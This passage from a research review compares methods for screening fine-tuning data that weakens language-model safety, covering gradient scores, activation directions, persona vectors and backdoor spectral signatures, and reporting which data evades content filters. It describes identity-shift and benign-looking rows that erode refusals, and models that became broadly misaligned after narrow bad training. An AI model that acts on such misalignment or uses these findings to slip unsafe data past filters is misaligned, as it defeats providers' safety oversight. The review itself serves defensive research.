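| Cosine | Pythia-1B | 58.4% | 46.6% | 0.5 |
| LESS | Pythia-1B | 70.4% | 51.5% | 1.5 |
| DataInf | Pythia-1B | 56.3% | 32.8% | 1 |
| EK-FAC | Pythia-1B | 57.1% | 31.3% | 4 |
| Dot product | Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% | 30.2% | 1.25 |
| Cosine | Llama-3.2-1B | 68.6% | 51.0% | 1.25 |
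| LESS | Llama-3.2-1B | 69.5% | 48.1% | 2.5 |
| DataInf | Llama-3.2-1B | 55.2% | 30.4% | 10 |
| EK-FAC | Llama-3.2-1B | 60.9% | 33.4% | 12 |
| Dot product | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1% | 23.4% | 8 |
| Cosine | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 44.2% | 8 |
| LESS | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.7% | 37.2% | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 78.2% | 76.6% | – |
| WildGuard | – | 82.7% | 81.7% | – |

The two best guard models beat every gradient score on average, even when the file contained no refusals. The gradient scores did best on JailbreakBench, where all five reached at least 99.9% on both 1-billion-parameter models. According to the benchmark, this is because JailbreakBench rows have a very regular structure, so their gradients resemble one another and stand out from those of ordinary chat.

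Adding 100 refusals to the JailbreakBench file lowered those scores to between 37% and 60%. A filter that separated the 70 harmful rows and the 100 refusals from everything else, but not from each other, would score about 41% (70 of 170), which is close to the lower end of that range.

Gradient scores can confuse refusals with harmful answers, even though the two should push the model in opposite directions. The likely reason is that the scores compare training examples with the gradient of a whole harmful example. That gradient reflects the example's topic, format and style as well as its compliance, and a refusal to a similar prompt shares most of these. *DATE-LM* also attributes the confusion to similarities in style.

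GradShield should have less trouble here, because its ∇S isolates the choice between refusing and complying. A refusal that begins with "I" raises S, so it should get a negative score, like the refusal in the two-weight example. This prediction is untested, because *DATE-LM* doesn't include GradShield, and Hu and colleagues didn't deliberately add refusals as benign rows to the files they filtered.

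Cosine similarity beat the dot product in every pair of averages in the table, often by more than ten points. Curvature estimates helped the dot product a little without refusals and hardly at all with them. They were also slow. EK-FAC took 12 hours on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with about four for fine-tuning. Neither curvature method could run on the 8-billion-parameter model in the benchmark's setting. For that model, the simpler scores took eight or nine hours, compared with 24 for a five-epoch fine-tuning run. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reduces the computation by calculating gradients only in the model's last four blocks, which makes scoring practical for about a million examples.

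The results are also quite unstable, which the averages don't show. For the 8-billion-parameter model, adding refusals to the XSTest-Response file raised the AUPRC of LESS from 61.5% to 74.4%. These refusals are benign, and adding benign rows can't raise AUPRC if the other rows keep their scores. Those scores must have changed, presumably because the researchers fine-tuned a different model on each file.

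Detection may not be the fairest test for a score that estimates damage. *DATE-LM* also removed the 30 highest-ranked rows from each file that contained no refusals, retrained the models and tested their safety. WildGuard had the better average AUPRC, but filtering with LESS produced safer models in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxicChat, 40.7% of prompts received the worst kind of answer without filtering, compared with 27.3% after filtering with WildGuard and 22.7% after filtering with LESS.

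The consistent direction suggests that gradient scores pick out more damaging examples, but other results in the same experiment make this less certain. Training only on benign data gave a rate of 32.0%, higher than after either filter, even though the filtered files still contained at least 67 of the 97 harmful rows. Either the filters also removed benign rows that weaken safety, or differences of this size are partly chance. The benign-only models also gave the worst kind of answer to between 33% and 62% of prompts from the other two datasets, so there was little safety for the harmful rows to remove.

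### Do influence estimates work on large models?

Gradient scores descend from influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

influence = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse converts the push from one example into the distance the weights would move before the other examples balanced that push. Leaving H out reduces the formula to a dot product of gradients. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating H⁻¹.

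Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether such estimates find harmful fine-tuning data. They mixed 20 harmful examples from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with increasing amounts of Alpaca data. When the harmful examples made up 8% of the set, they raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.24% to 90.5%. The researchers then gave each method a harmful test prompt with its answer, and recorded how often the training example it ranked most influential was harmful.

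| λ | Harmful examples | Random choice | Dot product, Llama-2 | Dot product, Mistral | DataInf, Llama-2 | DataInf, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 50% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 25% | 20 | 25% | 29.2% | 35.0% | 52.5% | 7.5% |
| 8% | 20 | 8% | 0.1% | 21.2% | 7.3% | 10.0% |

The ratios are based on the paper's results table, which lists 60 and 230 benign examples for the two larger sets. The paper's text gives 120 and 240 instead.

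The 0.1% is much worse than random choice, which noise alone wouldn't explain, so some benign rows must outrank the harmful ones for nearly every test prompt. In one example from the paper, the top match for an answer about insider trading is an explanation of linear regression. The odd benign row in the two-weight example would behave the same way, because a row with a very long gradient can have a large dot product with almost anything. Li and colleagues didn't test the cosine similarity of gradients, which removes the effect of gradient length. Comparing the model's internal activations put a harmful example first at least 96% of the time at every ratio.

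Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, one of which is that methods for large models can't estimate H⁻¹ well. Researchers add a small constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible, and Li and colleagues argue that when H has low rank, the result is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The computationally heavy correction then does almost nothing, which fits the similar scores of the methods with and without it. The argument is weaker in the few directions where the loss curves sharply. If the curvature there is nine times the added constant, the correction shrinks the gradient tenfold in those directions relative to flat ones.

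They also found that gradients become unreliable as fine-tuning converges, and that accuracy varied from one checkpoint to the next.

A basic objection to gradient scores is that weight changes may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved Llama-2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data removed its refusals. That comparison alone isn't decisive, because gradient scores depend on direction as well as distance. Stronger evidence comes from the model trained on the mixed set, which behaved like the harmful model but was equally far, at 0.16, from the harmful and benign models. The overall position of the weights is therefore a poor indicator of safety, though movement along one particular direction, such as ∇S, may be a much better one.

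Hu and colleagues reply that GradShield differs from influence functions because it doesn't use the Hessian and targets a specific safety measure. The lack of a Hessian can't explain GradShield's success, since the plain dot product also omits it and failed just as badly in Li and colleagues' tests. The target is a more convincing explanation, and so is the use of the starting model, which avoids the problem of convergence. GradShield's results show that a dot product of gradients can work on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, at least with 100 harmful examples and λ near 9%.

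Later work hasn't settled how reliable attribution methods are in general. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on data from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The examples identified were relevant on average, but some lacked the property in question. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of attribution methods can give an incomplete view of how data influences a model.

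The results disagree partly because the tests measure success differently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests that retrain the model on different subsets of the data from tests that check whether a method finds known examples. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. In an experiment on tracing facts with Pythia-1B, *DATE-LM* found that a simple search for shared words placed 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 17% for LESS. But LESS did better when the model was retrained without each method's top ten examples. The retrained model still gave the right fact 37% of the time after LESS's examples were removed, compared with 49% for the word search.

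The retraining test matters more for a provider that only needs a safe model. A provider that also has to explain to a customer why it deleted a row needs a method that flags rows a person would recognise as harmful.

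## How well do internal representations separate harmful examples from benign ones?

A model's internal activations can separate harmful examples from benign ones well, but only if a filter measures them along the right direction. SAFT, which takes that direction from the user's own file, found 59% of the harmful examples when they made up 30% of the data (900 of 3,000), and wrongly flagged about 22% of the benign ones. It probably does worse when harmful examples are rarer, because they account for less of the variation in the file. Filters that learn the direction from separate labelled data avoid this problem. One caught over 99% of harmful prompts, though in one test it also flagged 23% of ordinary instructions.

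### How SAFT scores a training example

Each layer of a language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar vectors. Choi and colleagues designed SAFT (safety-aware fine-tuning) on the assumption that harmful examples lie far from the average of a mostly benign file, and in a shared direction. The method has five steps:

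1. Run every example through the model and record one layer's activation vector, zᵢ, at the start of the response.
2. Compute the average vector of the whole file, μ, and subtract it from each zᵢ.
3. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector, v₁, of the matrix that has one centred vector per row.
4. Give each example the score sᵢ = ((zᵢ − μ) · v₁)².
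5. Delete every example with a score above a threshold, and fine-tune on the rest.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and v₁ is (0.8, 0.6). An example with the centred vector (4, 3) has a projection of 5 and a score of 25. An example at (1, −1) has a projection of 0.2 and a score of 0.04. The score is the squared projection because v₁ and −v₁ are equally valid singular vectors. As a result, a benign example at (−4, −3) also scores 25.

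SAFT can also average the squared projections on several singular vectors. SAFT needs no reference set of harmful examples, but Choi and colleagues use 100 labelled examples to choose the threshold and how many vectors to use, from one to four.

SAFT uses the activation at the start of the response because it separated harmful examples from benign ones better than the activation at the end. But a language model processes text from left to right, so the activation there reflects the prompt and almost none of the response. A refusal and a full answer to the same harmful question should therefore get nearly the same score. Each label in BeaverTails applies to the question and answer together, which limits how well SAFT can do on that dataset.

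### SAFT's detection results

The table shows how well SAFT detected the 900 harmful examples among 3,000 BeaverTails pairs (λ = 30%). The last column is calculated from the precision and recall.

| Singular vectors | AUROC | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | 54.0% | 58.9% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 0.671 | 47.1% | 65.9% | 31.7% |
| 4 | 0.666 | 43.3% | 75.6% | 42.3% |
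| 8 | 0.599 | 36.9% | 73.8% | 54.0% |
| 16 | 0.579 | 34.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| 32 | 0.593 | 37.9% | 62.4% | 43.9% |

With one vector, SAFT found 530 of the 900 harmful examples. Its precision was 54.0%, so it flagged 982 examples, including 452 of the 2,100 benign ones (21.5%). Flagging examples at random would give a precision of 30%, so SAFT is clearly better than chance but far from accurate.

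Using more vectors lowered AUROC. Choi and colleagues conclude that only a few directions carry information about harm, and they found that a few vectors worked best at every ratio from 10% to 30%. Across layers, AUROC rose from the early layers to the middle ones, peaked around layer 15 of 32, and then fell slightly.

Filtering with even this modest detector made the fine-tuned model safer than random deletion did. With SAFT, Llama-2's harmfulness score was 27.6% at λ = 10% (300 harmful examples) and 29.6% at λ = 30%, compared with 32.8% and 37.5% after random deletion. The score at λ = 30% was slightly lower than after perfect filtering by label. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, the score with SAFT was 14.8%, 1.5 points lower than after random deletion.

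SAFT's detection rates would be a serious problem in a file with few harmful examples, because most of the rows it flagged would be benign. In a file of 10,000 rows with λ = 1%, a recall of 58.9% and a false-positive rate of 21.5% would flag 59 of the 100 harmful examples and about 2,130 benign ones, a precision of about 2.7%. This calculation assumes that both rates stay the same when harmful examples become rarer, which is probably too generous to SAFT.

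### Why the harmful direction fades

SAFT only works if the direction of greatest variation has something to do with harm. Let Δ be the difference between the average harmful vector and the average benign vector, and suppose that the vectors in both groups have the same covariance, or spread, around their averages. The average of the whole file then lies a fraction λ of the way from the benign average to the harmful one. After centring, the benign group is at −λΔ and the harmful group at (1 − λ)Δ. The gap between the groups adds this much variance along Δ:

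(1 − λ) × λ²‖Δ‖² + λ × (1 − λ)²‖Δ‖² = λ(1 − λ)‖Δ‖²

The factor λ(1 − λ) is 0.21 at λ = 30%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. Even if the harmful examples differ just as much from the benign ones in all three files, they add only about a twentieth as much variance at 1% as at 30%.

Benign examples also differ from each other in topic, length, language and format. Suppose the variance within each group is 1 along Δ and 3 along a topic direction perpendicular to it, and ‖Δ‖² is 16.

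| λ | Harmful examples in 10,000 | Variance along Δ | Variance along topic | Direction SAFT would use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 4.36 | 3 | Harm |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.44 | 3 | Topic |
| 1% | 100 | 1.16 | 3 | Topic |

In this example, the switch happens at a λ of about 15%. Below that, SAFT would rank examples by topic, and its AUROC would fall to 0.5. The activations would still separate harmful examples from benign ones, because the two groups are four standard deviations apart along Δ. If the vectors are normally distributed, a filter that already had Δ would have an AUROC of 0.998 at any ratio.

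A second singular vector would recover Δ here because there is only one topic direction, but a real file can have many. If half the benign rows are maths problems and half are summaries, the gap between them adds variance of about 0.25 times its squared length. At λ = 1%, a gap only a fifth as long as Δ would add as much variance as the harmful examples do.

Rarity does make the scoring step easier. At λ = 50%, the two groups are equally far from the average, so the squared score can't separate them even along exactly the right direction. At 1%, the benign group is almost at the average and the harmful group is far from it. The difficulty at low ratios is therefore finding the direction.

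Choi and colleagues' results fit this argument only loosely. SAFT beat random deletion by 5.2 points at λ = 10% and by 7.3 to 9.1 points at the higher ratios, but there is also less to gain from deleting harmful examples when a file contains fewer of them. The benign rows also came from BeaverTails, so their format probably varied less than it would in a customer's file. Some of those rows are safe answers to alarming questions, and SAFT's main direction may partly measure how alarming the question is. If so, it would fade more slowly as the harmful fraction shrinks, but it would detect sensitive topics instead of harmful answers.

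Filters for backdoored data can also misclassify varied benign data as contaminated. *GradSentry* (2026) reports tests on question-answering datasets with no poisoned examples. One filter that groups examples into clusters kept only 52% of the WebQA dataset, and another kept 57% of CoQA.

### When an unsupervised direction works

SAFT's score had already worked well on image classifiers, where Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used it in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* to find training images with a backdoor. To create the backdoor, they put a small mark on images from one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and labelled them as another class. With 250 such images, 5% of the images with that label, the classifier misclassified over 90% of marked test images.

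To remove the backdoor, they trained a classifier on the contaminated set and took its activations for all images with a given label. They scored each image by the squared projection of its activations on the top singular vector, deleted the highest-scoring images and trained again. This removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. Misclassification of marked images fell to within 1% of the rate for a classifier trained on clean data.

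Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method succeeds. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The score separates the groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / λ

The condition therefore requires a gap between the averages of at least 4.5σ at λ = 30%, 7.7σ at 10% and 24.5σ at 1%. With a gap this large, some threshold has a recall above 1 − λ and a false-positive rate below λ, so more than half of the flags are correct. The method can also work with smaller gaps, and Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. But the required gap grows as λ falls, consistent with the variance argument.

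Backdoored images meet this condition more easily than ordinary harmful examples do. They all contain the same kind of mark, which *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes as a shared feature that creates one dominant outlier direction. Harmful examples about phishing, poisons and racial hatred may have much less in common. Tran and colleagues also took activations from a classifier that had already trained on the poisoned images, and that training amplifies the mark's signal because the mark predicts the label. When they applied the score directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak. SAFT uses activations from before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has not amplified the difference between harmful and benign examples.

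The third reason is that they searched each class separately, which removes the variation between classes. In one experiment, adding marked planes to the bird class raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. A provider could similarly try splitting a file into tasks before running SAFT, but fine-tuning files don't usually come with class labels.

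### Directions learned from labelled prompts

A provider that already has harmful and harmless prompts can calculate a direction from them without using the customer's file:

R = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

R is called the refusal feature because it is associated with a safety-trained model's tendency to refuse. R doesn't depend on λ, so an example gets the same score whether the file contains one harmful example or 1,000.

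Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, built a filter on this idea. They trained a teacher model on 5,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, paired with refusals, and 5,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, paired with helpful answers. An extra term in the loss pushed the activations of harmful prompts towards R and those of harmless prompts away from it. The filter removes a row from the user's file if the cosine similarity between its prompt's activations and R is above a threshold.

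The test files each contained 100 harmful rows and 900 rows from one of four benign datasets (λ = 10%). The precision figures below are calculated from the reported accuracy figures, and the last column assumes the same rates hold at λ = 1%, or 10 harmful rows in 1,000.

| Benign data | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at λ = 10% | Precision at λ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99% | 88% |
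| GSM8K | 100% | 2.3% | 83% | 31% |
| SST-2 | 99.9% | 4.7% | 70% | 18% |
| AlpacaEval | 99.9% | 23.0% | 33% | 4% |

The false-positive rate was highest on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that is probably closer to what people ask chatbots than news items or film reviews are. A direction that doesn't fade can therefore still have low precision when harmful examples are rare.

The near-perfect recall may not carry over to other data, because the harmful test rows and the teacher's training prompts both came from BeaverTails. In a test with harmful prompts from other sources, the teacher's F1 on ToxicChat was 87.0%, compared with 57.0% for Llama Guard 3 and 44.4% for OpenAI's moderation API. On JailbreakBench, Llama Guard 3 scored higher than the teacher, 88.7% to 79.8%.

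Like other filters that read only prompts, this one would probably also delete refusals to harmful requests, but the test files contained none.

The next table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 1,000 rows, with benign rows from GSM8K. In the first two result columns, fine-tuning starts from a safety-trained model. In the last two, it starts from a base model and uses the user's data together with 1,000 safety examples.

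| λ | Harmful examples | No filter | Llama Guard 3 as filter | Safety examples, no filter | Safety examples, teacher and its filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 16.2% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 300 | 57.3% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 500 | 71.3% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 0.9% |

The safety examples accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers at λ = 10%, and the teacher contributed more at 30% and 50%. For the safety examples, the teacher also supplied the probabilities that the new model learned from, so the last column doesn't isolate the filter's effect. In a separate comparison, adding only the filter cut harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.6%, although accuracy on the user's task fell from 47.9% to 46.5%.

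The Llama Guard 3 in this table is a version that Ham and colleagues fine-tuned on BeaverTails and Alpaca. After fine-tuning, it filtered about as accurately as the teacher, which suggests that the labelled data may matter more than the use of activations.

### Persona vectors

The same subtraction can produce a direction for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. The method starts with a written description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses, one with the trait and one without. If v is this direction and a is the activation for a prompt and response, there are two ways to score a training example:

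vector filter = v · a(prompt, training response)

projection difference = v · [a(prompt, training response) − a(prompt, model's own response)]

The projection difference measures how far the training response differs from what the model would have written. If the model already answers that way, the score is close to zero and training on the example will change little. But to compute it, the provider has to generate a response to every prompt in the file.

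*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) compares both scores with influence functions and shows that the projection difference roughly approximates a gradient score that targets v instead of a particular test answer. It is also much faster to compute. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and influence functions 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian.

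The main tests used four datasets in which half of the examples were bad (λ = 50%). The bad examples were extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths problems, so "harmful" has a wider meaning here. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers for evil or sycophancy.

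Both scores did well on medical advice and opinions, where the training data resembled the test questions. On maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. This is presumably because a maths mistake doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes the model worse. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses activations and both safe and unsafe reference examples to look for data that weakens safety.

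Kowal and colleagues also tested a natural mixture, the English part of OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. About 2–3% of the full collection is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. This result is promising for data with a low harmful fraction, but it doesn't show how well the filter detects toxic examples, because discarding 95% of the data could remove most of them even with a poor ranking. The experiment also doesn't show how many benign examples a milder filter would have to delete.

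Persona vectors also cover only traits chosen in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight vectors to compare two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. All eight had a perfect AUROC on held-out examples of their traits, but only the sycophancy vector separated the two sets for every fact. *Knowingly Wrong* concludes that the method can't flag data that causes a problem nobody anticipated.

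### Ratios without detection results

Among these studies, the lowest harmful ratio in a controlled test of individual examples is 8% (20 harmful examples), in Li and colleagues' activation comparison. SAFT's tests go no lower than 10% (300 harmful examples), and neither do Ham and colleagues' contaminated files (100 harmful examples). None of these studies reports recall and a false-positive rate for a representation score at λ = 1% or below.

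*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tests contamination as low as 1%, but it detects contaminated models rather than contaminated rows. It runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and compares the activations. In a model with 500 million parameters, this perfectly separated fine-tuning on data with 1% harmful medical advice from fine-tuning on clean data. The abstract reports the same result for four models, but the paper's formula gives a detection limit of about 4.5% for one of them. Even if the method works, a provider would have to fine-tune a model to learn that the file was contaminated, and still wouldn't know which rows to delete.

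The missing tests matter more for SAFT than for directions learned from labelled data. With a fixed direction and threshold, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same at any harmful fraction λ. SAFT computes a new direction for every file, and the benign rows help determine it. Its rates at 1% therefore have to be measured on files with 1% harmful data, using several kinds of benign data.

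## What if the damaging examples do not look harmful?

A filter that finds nearly every harmful answer can still leave in examples that do a lot of damage. In one experiment, 100 examples with no harmful content raised a model's attack success rate to 75%, and filtering with Llama Guard lowered it only to 53%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also weaken refusals. Scores based on a model's gradients or activations usually identify this data better than content filters do, but they rank examples on a continuous scale with no clear cutoff for the damaging ones. Such a file has no single contamination ratio, so the provider has to choose how much to delete.

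### Harmful content and harmful training effects

A filter for fine-tuning data can target harmful content, which a person or a guard model can judge by reading the example. It can also target the effect of training on the example, such as how much it lowers the model's tendency to refuse. Reading the text isn't enough to judge that effect, because it also depends on the model, the training settings and the rest of the file.

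Here, a damaging example means any pair that weakens safety when a model trains on it, whether or not its response complies with a harmful request. Damaging examples often look harmful. A full answer to a plainly dangerous question, for instance, is harmful to read and also trains the model to comply. But a pair with harmful content may do little damage if the model already answers that way, and one without it may do a lot. That is a likely reason why Choi and colleagues still got an unsafe model from benign-labelled pairs alone.

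### Identity-shift data

Identity-shift examples contain no dangerous requests or instructions, but they train a model to act as an assistant that puts obedience to the user first. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 of these examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

| Defence | Mean ASR | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
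|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 11.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 29% | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard | 53% | 25.4 |
| SafeInstr (adds safety examples) | 8% | 3.6 |
| BackdoorAlign (adds safety examples) | 11% | 16.6 |
| Safe LoRA (adjusts the weights afterwards) | 62% | 28.6 |
| GradShield | 1% | 0.8 |

Under the usual definition of a harmful example, this file has none, so λ is zero, although 9.1% of its rows are identity-shift examples.

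Llama Guard cut the rate from 98% to 7% when the harmful examples were explicit. Here its 22-point improvement could be due to variation between runs. The moderation API's 46-point improvement is too large for that. This is puzzling because the same paper found that moderation scores completely failed to separate identity-shift examples from benign data. Hu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

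They also describe identity-shift data as more damaging than red-teaming data, which gave an ASR of only 16%. That comparison isn't fair, because the identity-shift runs used three times the learning rate and five epochs instead of three, giving each example about five times the training dose. But the heavier training doesn't explain the damage by itself, since models trained with the same settings on the GradShield-filtered file had an ASR of 1% and wrote equally good summaries.

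Adding safety examples worked much better here than against explicit harm, where SafeInstr left the ASR at 93%. With this kind of defence, nobody has to find the damaging rows first.

### Narrow bad data that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

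Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Even so, a reviewer can't assume that subtler errors do less damage.

The effect depends on how much of the data is bad, but it doesn't begin at a single ratio. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern in GPT-4o's activations, the "toxic persona" feature, that strongly controls the misbehaviour. It became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data. This increase sometimes appeared before the model's answers showed any misbehaviour, so the model may not yet have been misbehaving at 5%.

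Whether the damage shows up also depends on the test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at any of these ratios, but they did give some to questions related to fish or the sea, and more often as the poisonous share rose. GradShield filters data only after a fine-tuned model fails a general safety test, so a provider that takes the same approach might release such a model without filtering its data.

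Mixing in unrelated data seems to dilute the effect without removing it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice, with and without added UltraChat conversations. The added chat slightly reduced misalignment in some fields, but the choice of field mattered much more. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) covers more ratios, with GPT-4o trained on coding, finance, health and legal data that was 10% to 90% correct. The lowest incorrect share was 10%, so the paper doesn't test smaller harmful fractions.

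### Bad examples are not equally damaging

A filter can recognise bad advice almost perfectly and still predict poorly which examples do the damage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, all of which WildGuard labelled unsafe. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time on a set of 44 questions.

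They then removed 20% of the examples (1,180), selected by different methods, and retrained the model 12 times for each method. Random removal barely changed the rate. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing those with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

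In another test, the advice was half good and half bad (λ = 50%). WildGuard separated the two with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence score. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard, probably because bad rows were plentiful. A filter that deletes a fifth of a half-bad file can delete almost only bad rows, so its effect depends on which bad rows it deletes. When bad rows are rare, telling good from bad matters much more, so WildGuard's higher AUROC would probably be a bigger advantage.

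These influence scores also rely on information that a provider doesn't have before fine-tuning. Paulo and colleagues computed them from the gradients of answers sampled from the misaligned model.

*Follow the Gradient* introduces SimpleLoRIF, a scoring method that compares each training example's gradient with the gradients of harmful outputs. The researchers tested it on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code (λ = 50%). The harmful outputs came from models already misaligned by training on insecure code, and were answers to questions unrelated to programming.

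| Model that computed the gradients | AUROC after insecure-code training | AUROC before it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.865 | 0.431 |

With the original models, the scores were little better than chance for Qwen and worse than chance for Mistral. A provider could fine-tune on the whole file, find that the model misbehaves and then trace the cause, but it couldn't use these scores to screen the file beforehand.

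Even the best of these results would give low precision when insecure rows are rare. If the scores of secure and insecure rows follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.865 corresponds to a recall of about 22% at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a file of 10,000 rows with 100 insecure ones (λ = 1%), the filter would flag about 22 insecure rows and 99 secure ones.

### Ordinary instructions that weaken refusals

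Training on Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and answers, can make a model refuse less. Two methods rank such examples by comparing their activations with those of refusals and compliant answers.

LARF, the method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, first looks for the layer with the most control over refusals. It strengthens and weakens each layer's weights by 10% or 20%, and counts how many harmless prompts the model then refuses. It picks the layer where this number changes most, which is layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B. It then records that layer's activations for a set of harmful questions, once with compliant answers and once with refusals. The score of a training example with activation z is

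score = cos(z, average for compliant answers) − cos(z, average for refusals)

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses similar pairs to calculate a compliance direction, v, which points from the average activation of refusals to that of compliant answers. It scores each row by the projection difference used with persona vectors, with v as the direction. To avoid generating a response for every row, it replaces the activation of the model's own response with the activation at the end of the prompt.

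They chose this direction after studying what benign fine-tuning changes inside Llama-3-8B. The fine-tuned model's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its activations on harmful prompts had moved towards compliance. The model apparently could still distinguish harmful requests but had become more likely to answer them.

Training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked as most damaging to safety raised Llama-3.1's attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39%. Training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised it to 18.5%, so the ranking accounts for about 20 points of the increase. Training on the 1,000 examples ranked least damaging lowered it to zero.

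Both papers claim that content filters struggle with this kind of data. To test the claim, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the rows by Llama Guard 3's estimate of how likely each was to be unsafe. The table gives the HarmBench attack success rate (ASR) after training on the top 1,000 or bottom 1,000 rows of each ranking.

| Model and data | Llama Guard, most suspicious | DataShield, most suspicious | Llama Guard, least suspicious | DataShield, least suspicious |
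|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 25.0% | 51.5% | 13.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 84.5% | 86.5% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 19.5% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 38.0% | 85.0% | 48.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 22.0% | 23.5% | 11.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 83.5% | 88.0% | 36.0% | 8.5% |

The rows the guard model rated most suspicious were nearly as damaging as DataShield's in three of the six cases, a better result than the claim suggests. But the Dolly rows it rated least suspicious were also very damaging, and for Llama-3.1 they did more damage than the ones it rated most suspicious. A low predicted probability of unsafe content is therefore weak evidence that a row is safe to train on.

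The LARF and DataShield papers report different results for some baselines. For Llama-3.1 trained on 1,000 random Dolly examples, the HarmBench attack success rate is 51.0% in the LARF paper and 13.0% in the DataShield paper.

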